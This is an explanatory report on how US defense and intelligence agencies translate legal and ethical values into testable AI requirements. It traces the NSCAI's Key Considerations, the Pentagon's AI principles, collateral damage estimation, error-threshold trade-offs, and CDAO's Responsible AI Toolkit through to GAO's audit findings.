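# Translating legal and ethical values into requirements for national-security AI systems

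## Laws, principles and the Commission's task, up to July 2020

American military and intelligence agencies work under laws written for people: the Constitution, federal statutes, human rights treaties and the rules of war. As these agencies buy and build artificial intelligence (AI), someone has to turn those laws into instructions for engineers. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that Congress set up in 2018, addressed this problem in "Key Considerations for Responsible Development and Fielding of AI". It published the document in July 2020 as part of its *Second Quarter Recommendations*.

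International humanitarian law (IHL), which US documents call the law of armed conflict or the law of war, obliges an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants. An engineer building software that scans drone video and marks vehicles for possible attack needs more detail than that. She needs to know which vehicles to look for, in what light and from what height, how often the software may mistake a farmer's truck for a missile carrier, and what should happen when the picture is unclear. The answers become a requirement, which is a statement of what a system must do, or must never do, that is specific enough to test. An invented example is "in daylight video from below 3,000 meters, the software shall mark no more than one in 1,000 civilian trucks as military". A tester can run 10,000 images of civilian trucks through the software and count the mistakes. The figure of one in 1,000 does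 not come from the law, so somebody has to choose it.

The law also binds people, not the machine that the requirement describes. In its *AI Principles* of October 2019, the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, quoted the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, under which legal duties in war fall on persons and not on inanimate objects. The person using a weapon must therefore hold back where the expected civilian harm would be excessive, but the law does not require the weapon itself to determine whether its target is military. Engineers must build a machine that lets that person, possibly far away and in a hurry, obey the law.

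### The values and their legal sources

The NSCAI drew the values it listed from the Constitution, statutes and treaties. The constitutional values are freedom of speech and assembly, due process, inclusion, fairness, non-discrimination (including equal protection) and privacy, for which it cited the First, Fourth, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. Due process means that the government must follow fair procedures before it takes away someone's life, liberty or property. Equal protection means that it may not treat people differently without adequate reason. The Commission also cited statutes that put these guarantees into practice, including the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, and two treaties that the United States has ratified, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the Convention Against Torture.

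For the armed forces, the list also includes the Uniform Code of Military Justice, international humanitarian law (IHL), the rules of engagement that commanders issue for each operation, and Directive 3000.09. The directive, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, is the only item on the list written specifically for such weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

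These sources differ in legal force, since the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive but no agency can waive a constitutional amendment. The Commission did not rank them, and it called the list incomplete. It acknowledged in a footnote that nations that share a value may interpret it differently.

Three rules of IHL matter most for targeting software:

- **Distinction.** Attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A pilot may bomb an ammunition depot but not the bakery across the road.
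- **Proportionality.** Attackers must call off an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage. A commander may not bring down a full apartment block to kill one sentry.
- **Precautions in attack.** Attackers must take feasible steps to reduce harm to civilians, such as waiting until a market has closed.

The principles of distinction, precautions and proportionality are not equally easy to turn into engineering requirements. Distinction at least resembles a sorting task, with right and wrong answers that a tester can count. Some precautions translate directly. The manual passage that the Defense Innovation Board quoted gives the example of a mechanism that deactivates a weapon after a set time, which an engineer can build and a tester can verify. Proportionality is the hardest to translate because it compares expected civilian harm with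 anticipated military advantage, and the two have no common unit.

### An earlier attempt to put numbers on the law

The Pentagon had already tried to quantify part of the proportionality question without AI. Its analysts use a procedure called collateral damage estimation to predict the civilian harm from a planned strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes the procedure as it stood in December 2015. It starts from five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Would another weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many casualties should the commander expect? And is that harm excessive relative to the military advantage, and must the decision go to a higher command?

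Analysts work through up to five levels of increasingly detailed analysis. At each they draw a hazard area around the target, and in the ordinary case they stop as soon as no civilian object lies inside it. The edge of the area is itself a chosen number. At the first three levels it marks the distance beyond which a person standing unprotected in the open, in a summer uniform, has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. If civilian objects remain inside the area after level four, analysts estimate casualties for each affected building:

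casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor)

The casualty factor is either 1.0 or 0.25, depending on the weapon, its fuze and how close the building is. Suppose half of an apartment house's 12,000 square feet of floor space lies in the outer part of the hazard area, and the factor is 0.25. If regional tables give 10 people per 1,000 square feet at night and 4 by day (invented figures), the estimate is 6 × 10 × 0.25 = 15 casualties at night and 6 × 4 × 0.25 = 6 by day.

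Analysts then compared these figures with the noncombatant casualty value (NCV), a number of expected civilian casualties that senior officials set for each operation. As defined in the Joint Chiefs of Staff glossary, the NCV includes injuries as well as deaths, though people often describe it as a count of deaths. With an NCV of 10, analysts would rate the strike in the example "low" and add the restriction "day attack only". With an NCV of 5, both estimates would exceed the limit, and the strike would need the approval of the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they had delegated that authority.

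So the NCV determined who had to approve a strike. Adams (2017) likewise described it as the most civilian casualties a decision maker could accept on his or her own authority. It could not have been a legal test, because the formula has no term for military advantage. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, nothing in the method "limits or increases the rights and obligations" of a commander under the law of war. A strike below the NCV could still be unlawful if the target was trivial, and one above it could be lawful if the target was important enough.

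The number was meant largely to let commanders end arguments with military lawyers, according to Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel who ran a drone operations cell in 2001. He told the trade publication Defense Daily that on the first day of the Afghan war, a lawyer stopped a strike on the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because nobody could prove who the four people around him were. Some months later, he said, US Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Later it depended on the target, and Gersten recalled 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) cited six defense officials who described a similar sliding scale, based on the target's value and location. It also reported that the Pentagon had given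 more approval authority to the commander of that war.

Referring a decision to a more senior commander did not guarantee closer scrutiny. Gersten said that when he woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for an NCV of 15, Austin told him "100 times out of 100" to do what he thought best.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledged that the estimates behind the comparison were also weak in places. The method leaves out weapon malfunctions, unpredictable passers-by and secondary explosions. The Joint Chiefs also noted that most collateral damage incidents come from misidentified targets, an error that no casualty formula can detect. In March 2017 a US bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that ISIS had planted in the building, killing more than 100 civilians. The officer who approved the strike did not know the civilians were inside, according to military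 documents cited by Defense Daily.

The Pentagon dropped the NCV in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that officials had not found it "either effective or useful". Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeter who advises the Dutch group PAX, agreed that it had served little purpose, because the military did not check predicted deaths against actual ones. Others wanted to keep it. Chris Woods of the monitoring group Airwars saw strong evidence that lower values led to less civilian harm, and Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch valued the NCV because it forced commanders to discuss civilian casualties at all. These views are compatible, since a number can prompt discussion and still be a poor measure if nobody compares it with what happened. Any error rate that an engineer writes into a requirement for AI carries the same risk.

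### Five principles for military AI

In July 2018 the Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board to propose principles for AI. The Board held closed expert sessions at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, took public comments, and had more than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians "cross-examine" a draft. It published five principles in October 2019. The Pentagon adopted them, with changes, on February 24, 2020, the date of the Associated Press article *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020). The first three adopted principles below use the wording in the Department of Defense's *A Closer Look*, and the last two use the wording in AQMeN's *US Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

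| Principle | Board's proposal, October 2019 | Pentagon's version, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use appropriate judgment and answer for development, deployment, use and outcomes | Personnel use appropriate judgment and care and answer for development, deployment and use |
| Equitable | Deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would harm people | Deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias |
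| Traceable | Technical experts understand the system; methods and data are open to audit | "Relevant personnel" understand the system; methods and data are open to audit |
| Reliable | A well-defined domain of use; testing for safety, security and robustness within it | Well-defined uses; testing for safety, security and effectiveness within them |
| Governable | Ability to avoid unintended harm or disruption; people or automatic mechanisms can shut down a system that escalates or otherwise misbehaves | Ability to avoid unintended consequences and to shut down a system that shows unintended behavior |

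The Pentagon made some significant edits. It removed "outcomes" from what people are responsible for, along with the references to escalation and automatic shutdown. It also changed "avoid" to "minimize" in the requirement on bias, a weaker standard but probably closer to what engineers can achieve.

Neither version settles much for the engineer with the drone video. "Governable" comes closest to a requirement, since a tester can try the off switch. "Reliable" requires testing but sets no passing score. "Equitable" gives no measure of bias, and "appropriate" judgment could mean an hour's review of each target or a two-second glance. The Defense Innovation Board also warned that some principles may override others depending on context, but did not say which.

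### The Commission and its document

The NSCAI drew the same conclusion five months after the Pentagon's announcement. It wrote that even where an agency has principles, "it can be difficult to translate the high-level concepts into concrete actions", partly because the issues differ with every use of the technology. It also noted that some national-security agencies had adopted principles, others were still drafting them, and others had none, although their systems would need to work together. The Commission knew the Pentagon's work firsthand, because Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired both the Commission and the Defense Innovation Board, and the Commission took part in the Pentagon working group that had helped the Board.

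The Commission had 15 members. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, led its work on ethics and responsible AI with Jason Matheny, Mignon Clyburn and José-Marie Griffiths. They addressed their advice at least to the heads of the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Energy, State, and Health and Human Services, the intelligence community and the FBI. They recommended five groups of practices, the first of which concerns values. The practices were meant to produce what the Commission called "derived requirements" for each system, whether an agency built or bought it.

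But the Commission could only recommend. It advised agencies to treat the practices as a minimum, but also let them weigh each practice against its drawbacks and decide that one was less relevant to a given use. That flexibility makes sense for bodies as different as the FBI and the Department of Energy, but it also means an agency could endorse the whole document and still write no requirement for a particular system. The Pentagon began building its own Responsible AI program in 2021.

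*Key Considerations* exists in several versions. The July 2020 volume contains an abridged text for officials and the public and an extended one with technical detail and legal footnotes. The Commission also issued the abridged text separately on July 22, as the NSCAI's *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). A revised abridged version is an appendix to the NSCAI's *Final Report*, which went to Congress and the executive branch on March 1, 2021. A month later, Horvitz, Jessica Young, Rama Elluru and Chuck Howell published the fullest revised text under their own names, as *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They updated the background with the AI principles that the intelligence community and the White House had issued since the first edition, changed "American values" to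 "democratic values" in many places, and presented the advice as useful outside government too.

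## How the 2020 and 2021 texts turn values into design choices

Horvitz and colleagues start by matching each value with practices engineers can adopt. Where values conflict with each other or with accuracy, they ask developers to choose deliberately, write the choice down and submit it for review. The table shows the 2021 matches, which they offered as examples rather than a full list. For each match, the last column adds a question that someone would have to answer before a tester could use it.

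| Value | Practice in the 2021 text | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Machine learning on encrypted data and models; multiparty computation; metrics for exposure to privacy attacks | How much may an attacker learn about one person? |
| Fairness | A definition agreed with stakeholders and open to inspection; tools that probe for unwanted bias | How large a gap between groups is too large? |
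| Inclusion | Accessible, learnable designs, with training | What share of users must manage the task? |
| Human rights | Limits on storing observational data beyond its specific use, or using it for another purpose | How long, and for which purposes? |
| IHL | Interpretability tools and cues that help an operator tell active combatants from civilians and people who have surrendered | How often must operators be right? |

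Multiparty computation lets several organizations calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. For example, two agencies could learn how many names appear on both of their watch lists without exchanging the lists. In its July 2020 fairness entry, the NSCAI asked only for tools that probe for bias. The 2021 edition added the definition agreed with stakeholders.

The human rights entry comes closest to a requirement. If an agency decides to delete drone video after 30 days, an engineer can program the deletion and a tester can check for files older than 30 days.

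In the IHL entry, by contrast, the operator applies the rule of distinction, not the software. An interpretability tool might highlight the part of an image that led the software to mark a man as armed, and a cue might show that the software's confidence is only 60 percent. The operator then decides whether he is a combatant, a civilian or someone who is surrendering. This fits the legal position that duties in war fall on people, as well as the NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter of the *Final Report* in which the Commission made "the continued centrality of human judgment" a guiding principle.

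But it means a tester can no longer measure only the software's error rate, because a highlight protects nobody if operators ignore it or trust it too readily. A tester would have to show operators several hundred images, with and without the aids, and count their mistakes. The entry sets no number of mistakes that would count as failure. Its only example is distinction, so it also leaves open what an aid for judging proportionality would look like.

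### Disallowed outcomes

The July 2020 text called for "logical limits on disallowed outcomes", meaning outcomes that policy forbids regardless of their benefits. In 2021, Horvitz and colleagues recommended that agency policy prohibit outcomes that would violate the listed values in any system, and that developers then work out which outcomes to rule out in their own systems. For example, an agency might decide that no software may put a person on a no-fly list without human review. The developers of a convoy planner might add that it may never send trucks through a hospital's grounds. Horvitz and colleagues also wanted agencies to update these policies periodically.

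The 2020 and 2021 texts cite a precedent from weapons and vehicle safety, the Department of Defense's 2012 standard *MIL-STD-882E*. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a set of local safety rules, still refers to it. Under the standard, engineers list a system's hazards, rate each by severity and probability, reduce the risk and verify that the reduction worked. An authorized official must then accept any remaining risk before people are exposed to it.

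The hazard ratings appear in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference presentation by Gill (2012). A hazard that could kill someone is rated "catastrophic". If it is also "improbable", which generally means a chance below one in a million, the overall risk is medium and an official may accept it. A separate level, "eliminated", applies only when the hazard can no longer occur, which training and warnings cannot achieve.

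A disallowed outcome corresponds to "eliminated" in the standard, but most of the standard concerns how much risk to accept rather than what to forbid. It covers only unintentional death, injury, illness and damage to property or the environment, so an agency would need its own severity scale for a privacy breach or a discriminatory promotion.

The IHL entry fits poorly with the standard's ranking of safety measures, because a cue that tells an operator a man may be surrendering is a warning device. The standard ranks designing the hazard out first and warning devices fourth out of five, ahead only of signs, procedures, training and protective gear.

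### Thresholds

Engineers cannot eliminate most errors, so they have to choose which kind to make more often. Software that looks for threats typically gives each record a score and flags those above an operating threshold. A false positive is a case that it wrongly flags, and a false negative is a real case that it misses. Suppose an agency screens the records of 1,000,000 travelers, of whom 100 are real threats, and its engineers offer two settings. (The figures in this example and those that follow are invented.)

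| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of threats caught (recall) | 90% | 70% |
| Threats found | 90 | 70 |
| Threats missed | 10 | 30 |
| Share of harmless travelers flagged | 1% | 0.1% |
| Harmless travelers flagged | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are real threats (precision) | 0.9% | 6.5% |

Choosing B spares about 9,000 people a false flag but misses 20 more threats. That is about 450 fewer false flags for each additional missed threat, so anyone who chooses B has judged a missed threat to be less bad than about 450 false flags, perhaps without realizing it. Someone who considers a missed threat as bad as 1,000 false flags should choose A.

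An agency can also start from the value judgment and calculate the threshold. Let p be the probability that a traveler is a threat, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Flagging the traveler has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not flagging has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 450 times as harmful as a false flag, the cutoff is 1/451, or 0.22 percent. This matches the table, where moving from B to A flags 9,019 more people, of whom 20, or 0.22 percent, are threats. The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate, meaning that about one in 100 people rated at 1 percent is a threat. The harm of a false flag also depends on what follows it, since a second look at a passport does much less harm than an arrest.

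Horvitz and colleagues explained the trade-off with a medical example in which a false negative delays treatment and a false positive leads to dangerous treatment for an illness the patient does not have. They added that spending more on data and modeling also changes the error rates, which makes setting the engineering budget a value judgment too.

Their account contains an error that was already in the July 2020 text. It states that a developer who raises the rate of true positives "will also raise the false negatives", but the last two words should be "false positives". Every threat is either caught or missed, so catching more threats reduces the number missed. Going from B to A in the table cuts the misses from 30 to 10 and raises the false flags from about 1,000 to 9,999.

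### Weights and limits

A system that recommends actions usually has to serve several goals at once. Its developers combine them in an objective function, a formula that the system tries to maximize, and often give each goal a weight. Imagine a planner for supply convoys that scores each route from 0 to 1. Route X scores 0.9 for speed and 0.3 for safety, and route Y scores 0.6 and 0.8. With a weight of 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on safety, the totals are:

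- Route X: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72
- Route Y: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.66

The planner picks X. With equal weights, it picks Y, which scores 0.70 to X's 0.60. The choice switches from Y to X at a speed weight of 0.625, a threshold the convoy's drivers probably don't know.

If the developers instead set a limit that forbids any route with a safety score below 0.4, the planner rejects X even when speed has a weight of 0.99. This is one way to prohibit an outcome, because no gain in speed can make up for a safety score below the limit. However, the limit depends on the safety score being accurate, and the planner also needs an instruction in case every route scores below 0.4.

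Horvitz and colleagues noted that omitting a factor embeds a value, just as weighting it does. If the safety score counts only attacks on the convoy, danger to villagers along the road has a weight of zero. They compared the results of badly specified objectives to the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which an enchanted broom keeps fetching water until it floods the house.

### Privacy against accuracy

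Encryption and multiparty computation hide the data that go into a calculation, but the result can still reveal information about a person. If a commander sees the number of people in a unit who have had psychiatric treatment rise from 40 to 41 on the day a sergeant joins, he can infer that the sergeant has probably had treatment. Differential privacy guards against this by adding random noise to results. A parameter, ε (epsilon), sets the strength of the protection. Adding or removing one person's record may change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε = 1 and 1.1 when ε = 0.1, so a smaller ε gives more privacy.

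For a simple count, engineers can draw the noise from the Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. Somebody has to choose ε, just as somebody has to choose a threshold, and that choice sets the standard deviation of the noise, its typical size, at √2/ε. At ε = 1 that is about 1.4, and the commander would see a figure close to 41. At ε = 0.1 it is about 14, and he might easily see 27 or 55. The same noise hardly matters in a count of 41,000, so strong privacy reduces accuracy most for small groups.

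Horvitz and colleagues left differential privacy to future research. They also listed multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, as research topics. Yet they had recommended multiparty computation and machine learning on encrypted data as practices to adopt, so an engineer could reasonably wonder whether these tools were ready.

### When definitions of fairness conflict

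Both texts illustrate a current challenge with a model from the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. It looks for service members who may soon become medically unfit to serve, so that doctors can treat them early or refer them for disability processing. Horvitz and colleagues compared the model to a system from the health company Optum that recommended patients for extra care. That system, which processed millions of Americans, put Black patients at a substantial disadvantage.

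They also warned that two definitions of fairness sometimes cannot both be satisfied, but they did not work through the case. Suppose the model assesses two groups of 1,000 service members each. In the first group 200 will become unfit, and in the second 100 will. In both groups the model correctly flags 80 percent of these people and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. If fairness means equal error rates, the model is fair.

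In the first group, however, it flags 160 people rightly and 80 wrongly, so 67 percent of its flags are correct. In the second, it flags 80 rightly and 90 wrongly, so 47 percent are correct. If fairness means that a flag should be equally reliable for everyone, the model is unfair. Engineers could bring the second group up to 67 percent by cutting its wrong flags from 90 to 40, but then the model would wrongly flag 10 percent of healthy people in the first group and 4.4 percent in the second. The model cannot meet both definitions as long as the groups differ in how many people become unfit and it wrongly flags anyone.

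The better definition depends on what happens after the model flags someone. The people it misses have the most cause to complain if a flag leads to early treatment, but the people it wrongly flags do if a flag ends a career. Horvitz and colleagues asked developers to document the definition they chose, the alternatives and their reasons.

### The trade-off record

They wrote that setting such preferences "requires someone or some organization to make a call about the trade". They wanted developers to record the trade-offs, the justification for what the system optimizes, and the acceptable thresholds for false positives and false negatives. Developers should acknowledge that performance figures are statistics over many cases and vary with the setting and workload. Developers should also consider which contexts call for different thresholds or weights, build controls that let an organization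 change them, and set limits where needed. "Appropriate experts/authorities" should review both the documents and the trade-offs the system makes in use, "potentially on a recurrent basis".

This does not specify who reviews or when. MIL-STD-882E is stricter. It requires a log of every hazard, including who accepted the risk, and Gill noted that a representative of the users must formally agree before an official accepts a serious or high risk. For systems that an agency buys, the NSCAI asked the office running the competition to require bidders to state goals in line with the recommended practices. Without a requirement like this, the vendor may choose the threshold.

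A record for the traveler example might look like this. Its reviewers and dates are more specific than the Commission's advice on such records.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Flag travelers' records for a human analyst |
| Choice | Setting B: catches 70% of threats, flags 0.1% of harmless travelers |
| Rejected alternative | Setting A: 90% and 1% |
| Value judgment | A missed threat is less bad than 450 false flags |
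| Reason | Each flag means a 20-minute interview; setting A would add about 3,000 hours of interviews with harmless people |
| Disallowed outcome | No traveler is refused boarding unless an analyst decides it |
| Evidence | Test on 1,000,000 past records; error rates may differ by airport and season |
| When to change | After a specific warning, the director may order setting A for up to 14 days |
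| Review | Head of operations and privacy officer, every six months |

Once the choice is written down, a reviewer can dispute it, for example by asking whether 3,000 hours of interviews outweigh 20 missed threats.

### Outside criticism

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021) responded to the July 2020 *Key Considerations*. The institute, a nonprofit, held a public workshop on the document in September 2020 and sent its comments to the Commission the following January. It strongly endorsed the document, which it found more practical than most of the 100 or more existing sets of AI principles. But it also asked for measurable outcomes for each technical measure, named individuals in charge at each agency, documentation that is public by default, and a way to update which outcomes are disallowed.

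The 2021 text partly meets the last two requests. It calls for periodic updates of the policies on disallowed outcomes, and a footnote recommends publishing documentation "to the extent feasible". Horvitz and colleagues credit input from consultations with academics, civil society, industry and agencies in general.

The July 2020 text already advised agencies to identify responsible actors, which partly covers the request for named individuals. The request for measurable outcomes is harder to answer. No single error rate would suit every agency, and the Commission did ask developers to write down acceptable error rates for each system. But it did not ask each agency to set its own figures for privacy, human rights and IHL, though it could have.

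Marc Rotenberg was harsher in *US Commission Sidesteps American Values in Recommendations on AI*, an undated commentary from the Center for AI and Digital Policy. He found that the Commission's draft recommendations often used the words "privacy", "fairness" and "transparency", but that no specific recommendation put them into practice. He was criticizing a different document, a 263-page draft that apparently became the NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020), published in October. The Commission could have replied that its privacy and fairness practices had been public since July, and the October volume has an annex that aligns *Key Considerations* with AI ethics principles.

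That reply would not settle Rotenberg's larger worry about whether defense agencies would apply national values to their own AI projects. He recalled Total Information Awareness, an earlier Pentagon program to track and profile Americans. The July advice to limit the reuse of observational data applies directly to such a program, but only if an agency adopts the advice and decides how strict the limit should be.

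## Writing values into Pentagon requirements from 2021, and what auditors found

On May 26, 2021, nearly three months after the NSCAI sent Congress its *Final Report*, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks told the Pentagon's senior leaders how to put the department's AI principles into practice. Her memo, *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (Department of Defense, 2021), mentions neither the Commission nor *Key Considerations*. The Commission could still have influenced the memo, since it had taken part in the working group behind the principles and Hicks's instructions overlap with its advice in several places.

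### What the Commission asked for in 2021

Chapter 7 of the *Final Report* is about when to trust a machine. The NSCAI wanted the people in charge of an AI system to be able to answer "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?" It found that agencies had no common metrics for this, so it asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to provide metrics and testing tools and update them regularly. It also asked the Pentagon to test AI continuously and restructure how it writes requirements.

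The Commission also wanted a full-time, senior official for Responsible AI in every agency critical to national security and in each armed service. Only the Pentagon had a dedicated lead at the time. Elsewhere, employees typically did the work voluntarily and part-time.

Chapter 8 covers privacy, civil liberties and civil rights. In *Upholding Democratic Values*, the web summary of the chapter, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence accepted that any agency deploying AI will have some false positives and false negatives. It concluded that the people affected need due process and a way to seek redress. In the traveler example, every harmless person the software flags would need a way to correct the record.

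The Commission also warned that a system that meets its requirements at first may later stop meeting them, so agencies should keep testing for privacy and fairness after deployment. But it said it would not try to "draw all of the lines" between permissible and impermissible uses, so agencies would have to do that themselves.

### Six tenets and 64 lines of effort

Hicks set six "foundational tenets" for carrying out the principles:

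- **Governance:** oversight and accountability, both in each part of the department and across it.
- **Warfighter trust:** training, plus testing that includes real-time monitoring and measures of the software's confidence.
- **Product and acquisition lifecycle:** tools and policies for managing risk from design through purchase and use.
- **Requirements validation:** Responsible AI in "all applicable AI requirements".
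- **Ecosystem:** cooperation with allies, industry and universities.
- **Workforce:** recruiting, training and keeping people who understand Responsible AI.

Requirements validation matters most for turning values into something testable. Hicks applied it to requirements including those that go before the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers that approves what the armed forces say they need. If a requirement limits mistaken identifications at that point, a vendor has to meet the limit and a tester has to check it; otherwise, the vendor has little reason to spend money on reducing those mistakes. However, Hicks did not describe what a requirement that incorporates Responsible AI would look like, and the word "applicable" lets an office argue that its requirements are exempt.

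She also created a Responsible AI Working Council of colonels and civilians of similar rank. Its members came from the armed services, the general counsel's office, the operational testers and the privacy office, among others. They had 150 days, until October 23, 2021, to finish a plan with practical actions, timelines and, where possible, metrics.

The plan, the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, appeared in 2022. It divides the work into 64 "lines of effort", according to *Artificial Intelligence* by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Pentagon assigned central guidance to its new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the successor to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. It left most of the execution to the military services and defense agencies, which had to find their own staff and resources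 for it.

### Following one concern through the Toolkit

The department's method for individual projects is the Responsible AI Toolkit, which it announced on November 14, 2023, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Defense Releases AI Toolkit*. The executive summary of CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* describes the Toolkit as the "cornerstone" of the Pathway. CDAO also called it a minimum viable product, meaning a first version to improve later. The sources CDAO named include guidelines from the Defense Innovation Unit, a risk framework from NIST and an engineering standard, IEEE 7000, but not the Commission.

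The Toolkit centers on a long questionnaire called the SHIELD assessment. The letters stand for Set foundations, Hone operationalizations, Improve and innovate, Evaluate status, Log for traceability, and Detect via continuous monitoring. CDAO published sample concerns about privacy, supply chains and outdated software components, but none that covered targeting or included numbers. The following case, about software that looks for missile carriers in drone video, and its figures are therefore invented.

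In the first step, Set, the team decides which laws and policies apply and writes down why. The law of armed conflict comes first on CDAO's list. The team also names the senior official who is accountable for the legal, ethical and safety risks, and it defines the intended use. In this case, the intended use is to search daylight video from below 3,000 meters and show possible missile carriers to an analyst.

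At Hone, the team writes a Statement of Concern, a sentence or two about a risk, with an estimate of its likelihood and impact. In this case it could be "the software may mark civilian trucks as missile carriers". CDAO then asks the team to translate the concern into three requirements. The operational requirement is that commanders can find missile carriers without endangering civilian drivers. The functional requirement is that the software sorts vehicles into military, civilian and uncertain. The technical requirement, which gives the concern a metric and a limit, is that the software marks no more than one in 1,000 civilian trucks as military.

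At this stage, CDAO also asks which type of error is worse in the circumstances and how the team will measure error rates for different sub-populations.

Suppose the first version finds 91 of every 100 missile carriers but marks four in 1,000 civilian trucks as military. At the Improve stage, the team raises the operating threshold and adds a tool that detects when an image is unlike those the software learned from, so the software can answer "uncertain" instead of guessing. *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?*, CDAO's guide to the Toolkit, suggests such tools for object detection as a way to meet part of the "governable" principle. The second version finds only 84 of every 100 missile carriers.

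At Evaluate, testers run the system on images of 10,000 different civilian trucks. It marks six as military, an error rate of 0.06 percent, which is within the limit. But five of the six are among the 500 water tankers in the set, so the error rate for tankers is 1 percent, ten times the limit. The team would have missed this if it had looked only at the overall rate.

Even a perfect score on the 500 tankers would have proved little. Software that misidentifies one tanker in 1,000 on average has a 61 percent chance of getting through 500 without a mistake (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61). To be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 tankers without a mistake, since 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05. These must be separate cases, not repeated frames of the same few tankers, so testing a strict limit on a rare kind of vehicle can be expensive.

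CDAO also tells teams at this point to confirm that their way of measuring a concept still makes sense. The share of trucks the software marks wrongly doesn't measure whether analysts catch the mistakes, so this team might add a test with analysts.

At Log, the team records its decision. An entry might state that the program manager approved the second version for daylight use below 3,000 meters, except near water-supply routes, until testers have run it on 3,000 tankers. It would add that this version misses 16 of every 100 missile carriers, up from nine, and explain why the team accepted this. Such an entry resembles the trade-off record that Horvitz and colleagues recommended. In a separate questionnaire, CDAO asks who is responsible for evaluating such trade-offs, so the team should be able to name the person responsible for the decision.

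The last step, Detect, continues as long as the software is in use. CDAO asks for a way to report failures and investigate their causes, and for whistleblower protection. The final stage of CDAO's *RAI Toolkit* covers changes in the software's surroundings and procedures for switching it off or returning to an earlier version. If the unit moved from a desert to a city full of delivery trucks, the 0.06 percent figure would no longer be reliable. The NCV lacked this kind of follow-up.

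CDAO labels some of the questions as gates, which a team should resolve before moving on. But it leaves the metrics and limits at those gates to each project team, because the team knows its own field. That is reasonable for an office that serves both hospital software and drones. It also means the people who want to field the software may decide whether to allow one mistake in 1,000 or one in 100. CDAO said that later versions would include suggested benchmarks for common uses.

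The Toolkit is also voluntary, though it has some indirect force through Directive 3000.09, the autonomous weapons policy, which the Pentagon has updated since the Commission cited it. Projects under the directive must now show that they have plans to be consistent with the AI principles and the Pathway, and they can use the Toolkit to produce the paperwork. But a project can have such a plan without specifying an error rate, and the directive might not cover software that only advises an analyst.

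Some values are hard to measure, and CDAO asks teams to identify which ones they expect to struggle with. Proportionality is probably one. Two programs at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, try to measure alignment with human values directly. In the Moment deals with medical triage decisions, and ASIMOV deals with ethical benchmarks for autonomous systems. In triage, experienced medics can disagree about whom to treat first, so a tester may be unable to say that the software chose wrongly. The tester could instead count how often it chooses as a given medic would, but someone would still have to decide which medic it should resemble.

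### What GAO found in ten projects

GAO published its review of the Responsible AI program on October 14, 2026, after a Senate report requested it. GAO surveyed ten components about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the review, lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defense agencies. The projects included automatic target recognition, the same kind of software as in the example above.

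The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), which also reported most of the counts below.

| Answer or finding | Components (of 10) |
|---|---|
| Had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet | 10 |
| Had set up oversight bodies in guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| Had taken steps to set up oversight activities in guidance | 7 |
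| Said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs | 7 |
| Did not know whether anyone would | 3 |
| Had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| Said no requirements for the project matched the Responsible AI tenets | 4 |

The components had made more progress with committees than with requirements. All ten had taken some action on governance, but four could not identify any requirement that matched the tenets. Hicks had asked four years earlier for Responsible AI to be included in all applicable requirements.

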